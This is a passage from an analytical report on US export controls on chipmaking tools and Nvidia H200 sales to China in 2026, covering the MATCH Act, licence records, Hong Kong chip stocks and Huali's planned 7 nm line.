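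### Which tools a 7 nm line needs

| Type of tool | Main foreign suppliers | Do the April letters reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) | No sign of it |
| Etching | Lam and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | The US companies |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | The US companies |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | Yes |

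The letters do not appear to cover lithography, the area where China depends most on foreign suppliers. No American company competes with ASML in immersion machines. However, the tools the letters do cover matter more at 7 nm without EUV than with it, because multi-patterning adds rounds of coating and etching that require more deposition and etching tools for each wafer.

A foundry with older scanners also needs more measurement. ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* lists three ways to improve overlay beyond what a scanner would otherwise achieve: limiting the combinations of machines that a wafer passes through, measuring more often, and stripping and repeating layers that come out badly. All three cost money or carry risks, so plants use them sparingly. A foundry with older scanners has to rely on them more, and the last two depend on finding errors. Losing KLA's machines would therefore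 make it harder for Huali to get good results from the ASML machines it already has.

### Overseas factories and foreign rivals

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had opposed the H200 sales, called the letters an "overdue and welcome first step". But he told Reuters that the letters would have no effect unless they covered everything the US toolmakers shipped, including from overseas subsidiaries. If a letter covered only exports from the United States, a company could fill the same order from one of its Asian factories.

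That gap could be large. Tom's Hardware reported that the three companies had combined revenue of $19 billion from China in 2025, although direct US shipments to China fell by 34 per cent. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China, from all companies, had been only $4.2 billion in 2024. Some of the $19 billion was probably for services, but most of the machines must have come from outside the US. BIS can write a letter to cover foreign-made tools that contain American parts or rely on American technology, but it is not known whether it did so in April.

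The toolmakers' own complaint is that competitors can make the sales they are denied. If Lam cannot sell an etching machine to Hua Hong but Tokyo Electron can, Hua Hong still gets a machine and only Lam loses. Reuters also said Hua Hong might replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. The argument is strongest for etching and deposition tools, where the American companies have capable rivals, and weaker for KLA's inspection tools, which are harder to replace.

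The rules on servicing are uneven too. American companies may not maintain machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for models they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The article estimated that as much as 25 per cent of some companies' revenue was at stake. McGuire wanted to stop the toolmakers from using their foreign factories, while the companies wanted their foreign rivals to face the same limits. Both assumed that controlling only some suppliers mostly moves orders to the others.

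### Chinese-made tools: announced, delivered and proven

Tighter controls also encourage Chinese companies to build their own tools, though their progress is uneven. ChinaTalk judged Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the standard needed for advanced chips. It cautioned that they might process fewer wafers an hour and that their makers would struggle to replace whole fleets of foreign machines quickly. But it judged that losing ASML's machines might stop advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years.

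There is little public evidence about the role of SiCarrier, the Huawei-backed toolmaker, in Huali's 7 nm research. Reuters' source for its involvement did not say which steps its machines performed or whether any of them would run in regular production. A machine can be very useful on a research line, where engineers have time to adjust it between batches, but still not be reliable enough to run around the clock.

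On 27 July The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV lithography machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026). ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent that day. Two days later, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

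The news contradicted at least one recent forecast. In June the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s, and put ASML's share of the market at 98.7 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). China was still behind a technical roadmap for its Made in China 2025 programme, which had called for domestic immersion machines before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

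"Mass production" overstates an output of five machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, described a move towards "limited commercial deployment". Reports differ on whether customers have received the machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five by 30 July and that chip plants were validating them at 28 nm. Three months later, Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers might receive a machine later in the year and that the tools were not yet ready for production. Both accounts could be true if the July machines were trial units that the plants had not yet accepted.

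| Equipment | Reported or announced | Delivered to a chip plant | Proven in 7 nm production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura's etching tools | Yes | Yes, on trial at an SMIC 7 nm line in late 2025 | Not publicly |
| SiCarrier's tools | Yes, in support of Huali's research | Unclear | No |
| Aishengna's immersion scanner | Yes, July 2026 | Five by July, according to DIGITIMES | No; on trial at 28 nm |
| EUV prototype | Yes, December 2025 | No | No |

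A scanner that works at 28 nm may not work at 7 nm, because a trial at 28 nm doesn't test the precise alignment that multi-patterning requires. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, forecast that China would complete its first viable 7 nm scanner by 2038. That forecast may be as pessimistic as the one from June, but supplies for the machine are also a problem. James reported that Chinese suppliers had less than 1 per cent of the market for immersion resist, the light-sensitive coating that every exposure requires.

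Before an Aishengna machine was good enough for fine layers, it could still help Fab 6 by exposing 28 nm chips or the coarser upper layers of 7 nm ones, freeing the ASML scanners for the difficult work. But Chiu puts the stock of DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chipmaking at 343, so 25 more by the end of 2027 would add only about 7 per cent, shared among three customers. Hua Hong's share might not go to Fab 6, because ChinaTechNews named the customer as Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company, which does not appear to own that plant.

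Chinese announcements in general also warrant caution. When Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) pointed to Beijing's record of overstating such breakthroughs. The prototype was reportedly not going to be commercially viable before 2030. CNAS considered China's easy access to older foreign lithography machines a larger problem.

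### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, shortly before the letters, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to close this gap. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, went much further than the letters. It named Hua Hong and covered any plant that Hua Hong owned, had ever owned or shared an owner with. That would have included Fab 6 and 8a, and the listed company's plants for older chips. The bill did not name SiCarrier, but it covered any facility belonging to a Chinese toolmaker, which would also have cut off foreign components for Chinese tools.

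The bill also barred sales of immersion DUV machines to almost all of China, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It exempted only existing plants whose owners were headquartered outside China and the other countries of concern. Current Dutch rules let ASML sell its less accurate models, which makes sense only if those machines cannot make advanced chips. SMIC's use of multi-patterning, and the ways of improving overlay that ChinaTalk describes, show that a determined chipmaker can get around much of that limit. The American Enterprise Institute similarly proposed judging lithography machines by what they could make instead of what buyers said they would make.

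The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match the American restrictions, with one possible 90-day extension. If they did not, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. US rules normally cover a foreign-made product only if it contains a minimum share of controlled American content. The bill set that minimum at zero for these tools, so a single controlled American component would be enough. Its ban on servicing included repairs, training, software updates and remote advice. ChinaTalk wrote that the law would make the controls almost impossible to change, but the version introduced would have expired after five years.

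The sponsors soon narrowed the bill. According to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, the new version would still stop foreign companies from selling to SMIC, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC for plants that could not receive American tools. Companies would still need a licence to service equipment at the covered plants, but officials would no longer have to refuse it.

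It is unclear whether the narrower bill still named Hua Hong. After the April revision, Tom's Hardware referred to five named companies, the same number as in the first version, not counting toolmakers. ChinaTalk listed only SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. If ChinaTalk is right, the bill would apply to Fab 6 only after US officials decided it made advanced chips, and Hua Hong's older plants would not be covered.

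The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the MATCH Act, and in July senior senators put the act and two bills on AI chips into an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The administration had not yet taken a public position on the three bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Jim Banks's office, 2026). Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

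The bill looked unlikely to pass until a November scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills to the defence package. Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Under the terms Faisal describes, ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, but would not face an outright ban. Congress still had to release and pass the final text, and Reiners expected the White House to have considerable freedom in how strictly it enforced the law.

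### Whether a servicing ban would work

Servicing matters to Hua Hong because no ban on sales would affect the ASML machines already in Chinese plants. Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron work full-time at customers' plants, calibrating the tools and replacing worn parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year without these engineers. CNAS (2026) also reported an expert view that China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running.

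ChinaTalk was less sure. Most of these engineers are Chinese and live in China, so local chipmakers could hire them, perhaps at higher pay. Parts would be a harder problem. An immersion scanner needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and it was unclear from the bill whether those suppliers could still deliver. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and there is a large unofficial trade in parts. A servicing ban would probably make the scanners less reliable and more expensive to run, a serious handicap because each 7 nm wafer needs so many exposures.

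ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the law would speed up Chinese development of competing technology, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML had a strong interest in this argument. It expected about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Naura's progress after the 2023 restrictions gives the argument some support, but Beijing was already paying for domestic scanners while ASML could still sell to most Chinese customers. China would therefore pursue domestic scanners without a ban, though a ban might add urgency.

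Chiu argued nearly the opposite, that foreign servicing helps China make progress on its own machines and that Washington could restrict it under existing rules. US allies would object. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" in late November and promised to raise it with Trump (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Reiners warned that China could retaliate against the Netherlands, and recalled that Beijing's 2025 rare earth controls had affected European as well as American companies.

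### Tightening tools while loosening chips

The April letters came about three months after BIS opened the way for H200 sales. The administration has not published an explanation covering both policies, but its arguments for selling chips suggest one. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers on American technology, Washington should let them buy Nvidia's chips and make it hard for Huawei to produce alternatives. On this view the two policies support each other, because chip sales reduce demand for Chinese chips and tool controls reduce the supply. A Chinese foundry about to make 7 nm chips for Huawei would then be an obvious target.

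An H200 starts adding to China's computing power within weeks of delivery, but it ages, and Washington can block further sales. A chipmaking tool may take a year or more to contribute to a finished AI chip, but it can then help make new chips for many years. Tools are easier to track than chips because they are large, there are few of them and they need regular maintenance, while smugglers can move chips in ordinary servers. But Washington needs the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate in restricting tools, whereas it can block sales of Nvidia's chips under its own rules.

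Critics who see a contradiction assume a different aim for the tool controls, which is to limit the computing power available to China's laboratories and armed forces. If that is the aim, selling the H200 undermines the controls. The January cap would allow sales of more computing power than China's whole chip industry was likely to make in a year, so it would make little sense to delay one new production line. Most supporters of the bills in the defence package would remove the contradiction by restricting both chips and tools.

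The two policies may also reflect disagreement in Washington. ChinaTalk found that the government was not united on chip controls, and that BIS had made no substantial update to them since December 2024. It suggested that a law could suit the administration, because its negotiators could tell Beijing that Congress had left them no choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had welcomed another China bill for that reason.

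Even if Washington intended the policies to work together, they would do so only if China bought the chips, and a tool ban makes that less likely. The letters gave Chinese analysts who already worried about depending on the H200 a new example of American suppliers halting deliveries at short notice. They came weeks after Huang said that Nvidia was restarting production for China.

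## May to December 2026: H200 licences, few deliveries and Nvidia's halt

By mid-May 2026 the US government had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not delivered a chip to any of them. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, relaying a Reuters report of 14 May, named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among the buyers, along with distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips. Small deliveries began in the summer, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. Until then the Chinese government, which had held back H200 imports since January, limited the trade far more than the US government did.

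### The American licences

On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS's records of AI chip licences for China. Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The licences covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868 chips in 21 applications, and dates BIS's summary to 11 May.

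That total is very close to CNAS's January estimate of the US cap, about 890,000 H200-equivalents. The match may be partly luck, because CNAS had to guess at Nvidia's sales and the records count chips rather than computing power. Still, it suggests that by May BIS had licensed most of what its rule allowed. Nvidia said the approvals covered "limited volumes". They were limited compared with the 3.4 million chips requested, but were more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese plants to make in all of 2026.

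The records also suggest that the limit for each company was probably 75,000 chips in May. BIS approved exactly 75,000 for Alibaba, and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, which looks like two allowances of 75,000. In August the Financial Times put the limit at 100,000. BIS could have raised it after May, but The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* pointed out that no other source had documented an increase from 75,000.

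Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Chris McGuire of CFR called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the list, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. That percentage matches the four companies' share of the chips approved for sale (272,000, or 31 per cent), but BIS had marked the licences "Approved, not shipped", so it does not measure deliveries. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to sell through companies that might be fronts for chip smugglers.

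BIS seems to have been willing to license H200 sales. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in The Information, cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the agency's head, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

### No deliveries by the Beijing summit

In mid-May President Trump flew to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping. He had left Jensen Huang off the delegation but changed his mind and collected him in Alaska, where Air Force One was refuelling. The Next Web expected Huang to ask Beijing to accept the H200s Washington had already licensed, and the Chinese side to ask for looser US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. BIS had halted tool shipments to two Hua Hong plants about three weeks earlier.

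Chinese companies had placed orders but were waiting for their government, which was reviewing the security of its technology supply chains. Nvidia had also reportedly been demanding full payment in advance, so a company that ordered without Beijing's approval might pay for chips it could not import.

Deliveries stalled partly because the United States required the chips to pass through its territory, and Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with them there, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). This worry can't have been decisive, because Beijing later let ByteDance and Tencent take H200s while the requirement was still in force.

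US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different explanation in May, saying the Chinese government had not let companies buy the chips because it was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but the instructions Chinese companies received over the summer fit his account well. In June Beijing also drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres.

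### Ten thousand chips at a time

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "very few" H200s had gone to China. He called the quantity sent to the mainland and Hong Kong "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Washington had just approved a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese companies to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

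That month Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, and approvals might total fewer than 200,000 H200s. The Information reported this, and Reuters relayed it in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A total below 200,000 would be less than half of the more than 400,000 chips that Beijing had conditionally cleared for three companies alone in January, and less than a quarter of what BIS had approved.

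Chinese laboratories were already using more local chips for inference, but most still relied on Nvidia for training. Allowing the H200 only for training let Beijing admit the chip where Chinese ones were weakest and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times. That was about 13 per cent of what a company with a 75,000-chip licence could buy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that a few other companies might soon get similar shipments. Each purchase still needed specific approval from the NDRC, China's planning agency. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, which summarises the Financial Times report, attributes China's decision to allow the shipments to concern that a lack of chips was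 slowing Chinese AI developers in their competition with American ones.

### Why the chips went to Hong Kong

Beijing also told the companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to protect Chinese chipmakers. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, this instruction covered most of each company's US-licensed allowance. Regulators suggested Hong Kong, where the companies could use the chips.

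Hong Kong belongs to China but has its own customs authority. Goods from abroad enter under Hong Kong's rules and become mainland imports only if they cross the internal border. The January order to mainland customs agents therefore did not stop chips at Hong Kong's port or airport. More than half of China's chip imports, worth some $124 billion between January and May, already passed through the city.

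American export rules, by contrast, treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in November. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse had therefore entered China under American rules but not under Chinese ones. Nvidia needed a licence to send H200s to Hong Kong, and its licences for Chinese customers covered use there.

Engineers on the mainland can use such a chip over a network. The chips in a cluster exchange data constantly during training, but that traffic stays inside the data centre. The engineers only have to send in code and training data, monitor progress and collect the finished model. For example, a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry in less than 14 minutes. A delay of a few hundredths of a second between Beijing and Hong Kong makes almost no difference to a training run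 that lasts weeks.

Keeping the chips in Hong Kong may protect Huawei even if the engineers can use them, because the city can't run very many. It lacks suitable data centres, and a power shortage makes it hard to build more of them quickly. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts and 600,000 would need 420, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. The instruction therefore limits how much H200 computing power companies can use, without a published quota. It also leaves space and electricity in mainland data centres for Chinese chips, and Beijing could still let the H200s into the mainland quickly if shortages got worse.

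It is unclear how many of the first 20,000 chips went to the mainland. The Next Web doubted that the chips had gone there, but Reuters' sources said in November that China had let some chips into the country in recent months.

### How many chips moved

Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended 25 October. Earlier in November, two people had told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland.

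| Quantity | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals by 11 May | 879,868, including AMD's MI325X | BIS records |
| Purchases Beijing might allow, July | fewer than 200,000 | The Information |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | about 20,000 | Financial Times |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, August to October | about 89,000 | $2.4 billion at $27,000 a chip |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 | Reuters, two people |

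The estimate of 89,000 uses the price that Reuters' sources gave in December 2025. It would be too high if Nvidia charged more or if the $2.4 billion includes other Hopper products, such as the H20. One of Reuters' sources said in November that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which would probably come to less than 89,000. The difference could be chips that server makers such as Lenovo had bought but not yet passed on, or chips that customers were using in Hong Kong.

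The stock in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with the other figures. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia cannot have sold more than a small part of them by 25 October. Most of the stock presumably still belonged to Nvidia, which was holding about half a million H200s in August, according to the Financial Times. But sending chips to Hong Kong counts as exporting them to China, and Kessler had testified in mid-July that there had been hardly any such exports. Unless the two sources were mistaken about the number or the location, Nvidia or its partners moved several hundred thousand chips there in less than four months. If the sources were right, Nvidia had used most of its US licences by November, and the chips mainly still needed Beijing's permission.

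Chinese companies still wanted the H200. By the end of October, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight of the chips, about three times the price a year earlier. Three people told Reuters that small quantities were reaching the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

The three largest buyers had also turned to a weaker product. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter, though the figure is for orders rather than deliveries. In 2025 Beijing had kept a similar card, the RTX 6000D, out of China.

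89,000 H200s would provide less than a quarter of the computing power of the chips that CNAS expected Chinese plants to make in 2026. Deliveries on this scale were too small to test the argument that H200 sales would take business from Huawei, especially since Beijing was deciding who could buy the chips and for what purpose.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On the same earnings call, Kress said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress, the finance chief, had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

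*英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, observed that Nvidia's new management was clearly more cautious about China after Huang left. The board had just set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. This makes a political motive for the halt plausible. But Nvidia has not publicly said when shipments stopped, and if they stopped before 12 November, the change of management can't have been the cause.

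Beijing's restrictions provide a simpler commercial explanation. About 600,000 chips were reportedly in Hong Kong and large imports had not been approved, so Nvidia had little reason to send more. That would explain a pause in new shipments, but it explains less well why Nvidia would stop supplying the few customers who had Beijing's permission and had just brought in $2.4 billion in a quarter. The two explanations are compatible, since a company under political attack at home would find it easier to give up a trade that was already mostly blocked.

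There is no public evidence that either government ordered the halt. On 19 November, after Mast released the licence records, Nvidia repeated that it had stopped shipping "despite receiving some licenses", which suggests that the licences remained valid. So from mid-November Nvidia's own decision was the immediate limit on new sales. Beijing was still refusing to approve large imports, which would have kept most of the chips off the mainland even if Nvidia had kept shipping.

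Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump assured it that Huang posed no risk to national security, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). Huang had lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China, but coverage up to 4 December doesn't mention sales resuming after his return. The Justice and Commerce departments were investigating whether Nvidia's customers had illegally sent advanced chips on to China, and members of both parties wanted tighter export laws.

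Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House lawmakers had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not agree to appear on 17 December. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Restarting sales during these inquiries would have been politically difficult for Nvidia and the administration.

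### Chips outside China

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's hardware without importing it, by running their work in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Those data centres might contain Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not sell to China at all. US rules had required a Chinese-owned data centre abroad to get a licence to buy advanced chips. But a Chinese customer renting time on chips owned by a Malaysian company generally did not need one, because it was buying a service.

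On 31 May BIS clarified that the licence requirement applied to companies with headquarters in China or Macau wherever they operated. The guidance concerned a potential loophole through which Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have obtained Blackwell chips. At the July hearing Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, complained that the guidance let them keep any Blackwell chips they already had. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. US rules already counted Hong Kong as part of China, and the H200s there had licences, although The Next Web thought the clarification also closed the route through the city.

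Renting remained possible for another five and a half months. BIS was reviewing the practice by August, and in July Nvidia had cut more than half its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers. The agency filed a new rule on 16 November, in the week after Huang resigned, and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main changes:

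- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS saw a risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must report the sale.
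- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unvetted designer falls outside the AI chip controls.

The last of these could matter most to Chinese foundries. Since the Sophgo case, BIS has expected foundries to assume that an unfamiliar designer's advanced chip needs a licence. The harder it is to overcome that assumption, the more Chinese designers have to rely on SMIC or, if its 7 nm process works, Huali.

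The effect of the restriction on renting is less predictable. A company that had been training models on Blackwells in Malaysia will need to replace that computing power. The obvious substitutes are Chinese chips and H200s, and Beijing would decide which of them companies could use. It could let in the H200s held in Hong Kong to relieve the shortage, or keep them out and leave companies to compete for Huawei's limited output. The new rule would strengthen Chinese chipmakers only if Beijing kept the H200s out, and the chipmakers would still need the capacity to fill the orders.

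The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Agencies do not usually attribute their own regulations to others, so the statement suggests that the push to tighten controls came from elsewhere in the administration. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That was accurate for Blackwell chips, but the January policy on the H200 did not change, and Commerce cited it again that week to defend its approvals.

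### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress was preparing further restrictions. The package for the annual defence bill included the MATCH Act and two bills on finished chips, and the allegations about Huang made such laws more likely, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), a Reuters story. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. This requirement is aimed at smuggling and would not reduce the number of chips that BIS could license.

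The other bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal says the H200 would remain subject to case-by-case review. BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so the bill's immediate effect would be to stop Trump or his officials from changing that policy as they changed the one on the H200.

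If the defence bill becomes law on those terms, Nvidia could resume H200 sales whenever it and Beijing were willing, but could not replace the chip with a Blackwell model before the middle of 2028, when the H200 will be more than four years old.

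## May to December 2026: China's 7 nm capacity and what Hua Hong's line could add

When Nvidia confirmed in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, Huali had about six weeks left to meet its first 7 nm production target of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. English and Chinese coverage up to early December does not appear to report any finished chips from the line, its yield or a delay. If the line ran at 3,000 wafers a month with the yield that CSIS's source gave for SMIC's AI chips, it could add the computing power of roughly 18,000 H200s a month. At that rate, it would take nearly three years to match the H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Huali's customers would also need a lot of high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China.

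### Huali's line since April

Most of what the Hua Hong companies have published since April is about older chips. Hua Hong Grace, the listed foundry company, completed its purchase of Huali Microelectronics in the third quarter and announced record revenue of $987 million for that quarter. It said it had one plant for 300 mm wafers in Shanghai, two in Wuxi, and three plants for smaller wafers. The Shanghai plant must be Fab 5, which came with Huali Microelectronics, so Fab 6 is still outside the listed company.

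The company's spending also suggests that it isn't developing a 7 nm process. Hua Hong Grace's third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), puts research and development spending at 429 million yuan, 25 per cent less than a year earlier. The figures for both years include Huali Microelectronics. A foundry trying to get a 7 nm line running would be unlikely to cut its research spending by a quarter.

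Hua Hong Grace is expanding in products that do not require 7 nm technology. On 4 December it told investors that it was still installing and adjusting equipment at the third phase of its Wuxi site and would start production there in 2027. DIGITIMES described the phase as a $4.17 billion project to make specialty chips, with a capacity of 55,000 wafers a month. Li (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion*, reported that the company also hoped to profit from AI data centres by making power management chips and silicon photonics, which carry data as light.

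Hua Hong Semiconductor's May reply to the Shanghai exchange lists companies that its parent controlled at the end of 2025. They include Huali Integrated Circuit and the unnamed "Company A" and "Company B", the second of which also manufactures chips. Hua Hong has created separate companies for big new plants before, including for Fab 7 and Fab 9 in Wuxi, so Company B could own 8a, the unfinished plant that US officials named in their April letters. The filing doesn't give Company B's location or products.

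Biren, the only designer that a source had linked to the line, has since said that it was buying chip manufacturing and packaging from Chinese companies by late November. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reported this, citing the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald. Buying from Chinese companies fits the March report of a tape-out at Huali, but Biren didn't name its foundry, which could equally be SMIC.

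The lack of news is only weak evidence that the project is in trouble. The deadline has not passed, and the parent company doesn't have to publish anything about Fab 6. Everyone involved has also had a good reason to keep quiet since the US letters, because announcing successful production would give American officials a stronger case for refusing licences.

### The shortage of 7 nm wafers

Huali would have no difficulty finding customers. In July, Liang and Li (2026) wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that the shortage of SMIC's 7 nm capacity was a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than Chinese companies' ability to design chips. The 15 "chipmakers" mostly design chips and depend on foundries to make them. Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* that more than ten Chinese companies had AI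 chips ready to run a new model from the developer SenseTime on the day of its release in November. They included Huawei, Biren, Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX.

Public estimates of the capacity the designers share are rough. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's February figure of fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. An even split among 15 designers would give each at most about 1,300. But Huawei gets the largest share, and it needs part of that for phones.

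Huali's first 3,000 wafers a month would raise this national total by at least 15 per cent but provide less than 4 per cent of the increase needed to reach Beijing's reported target of 100,000.

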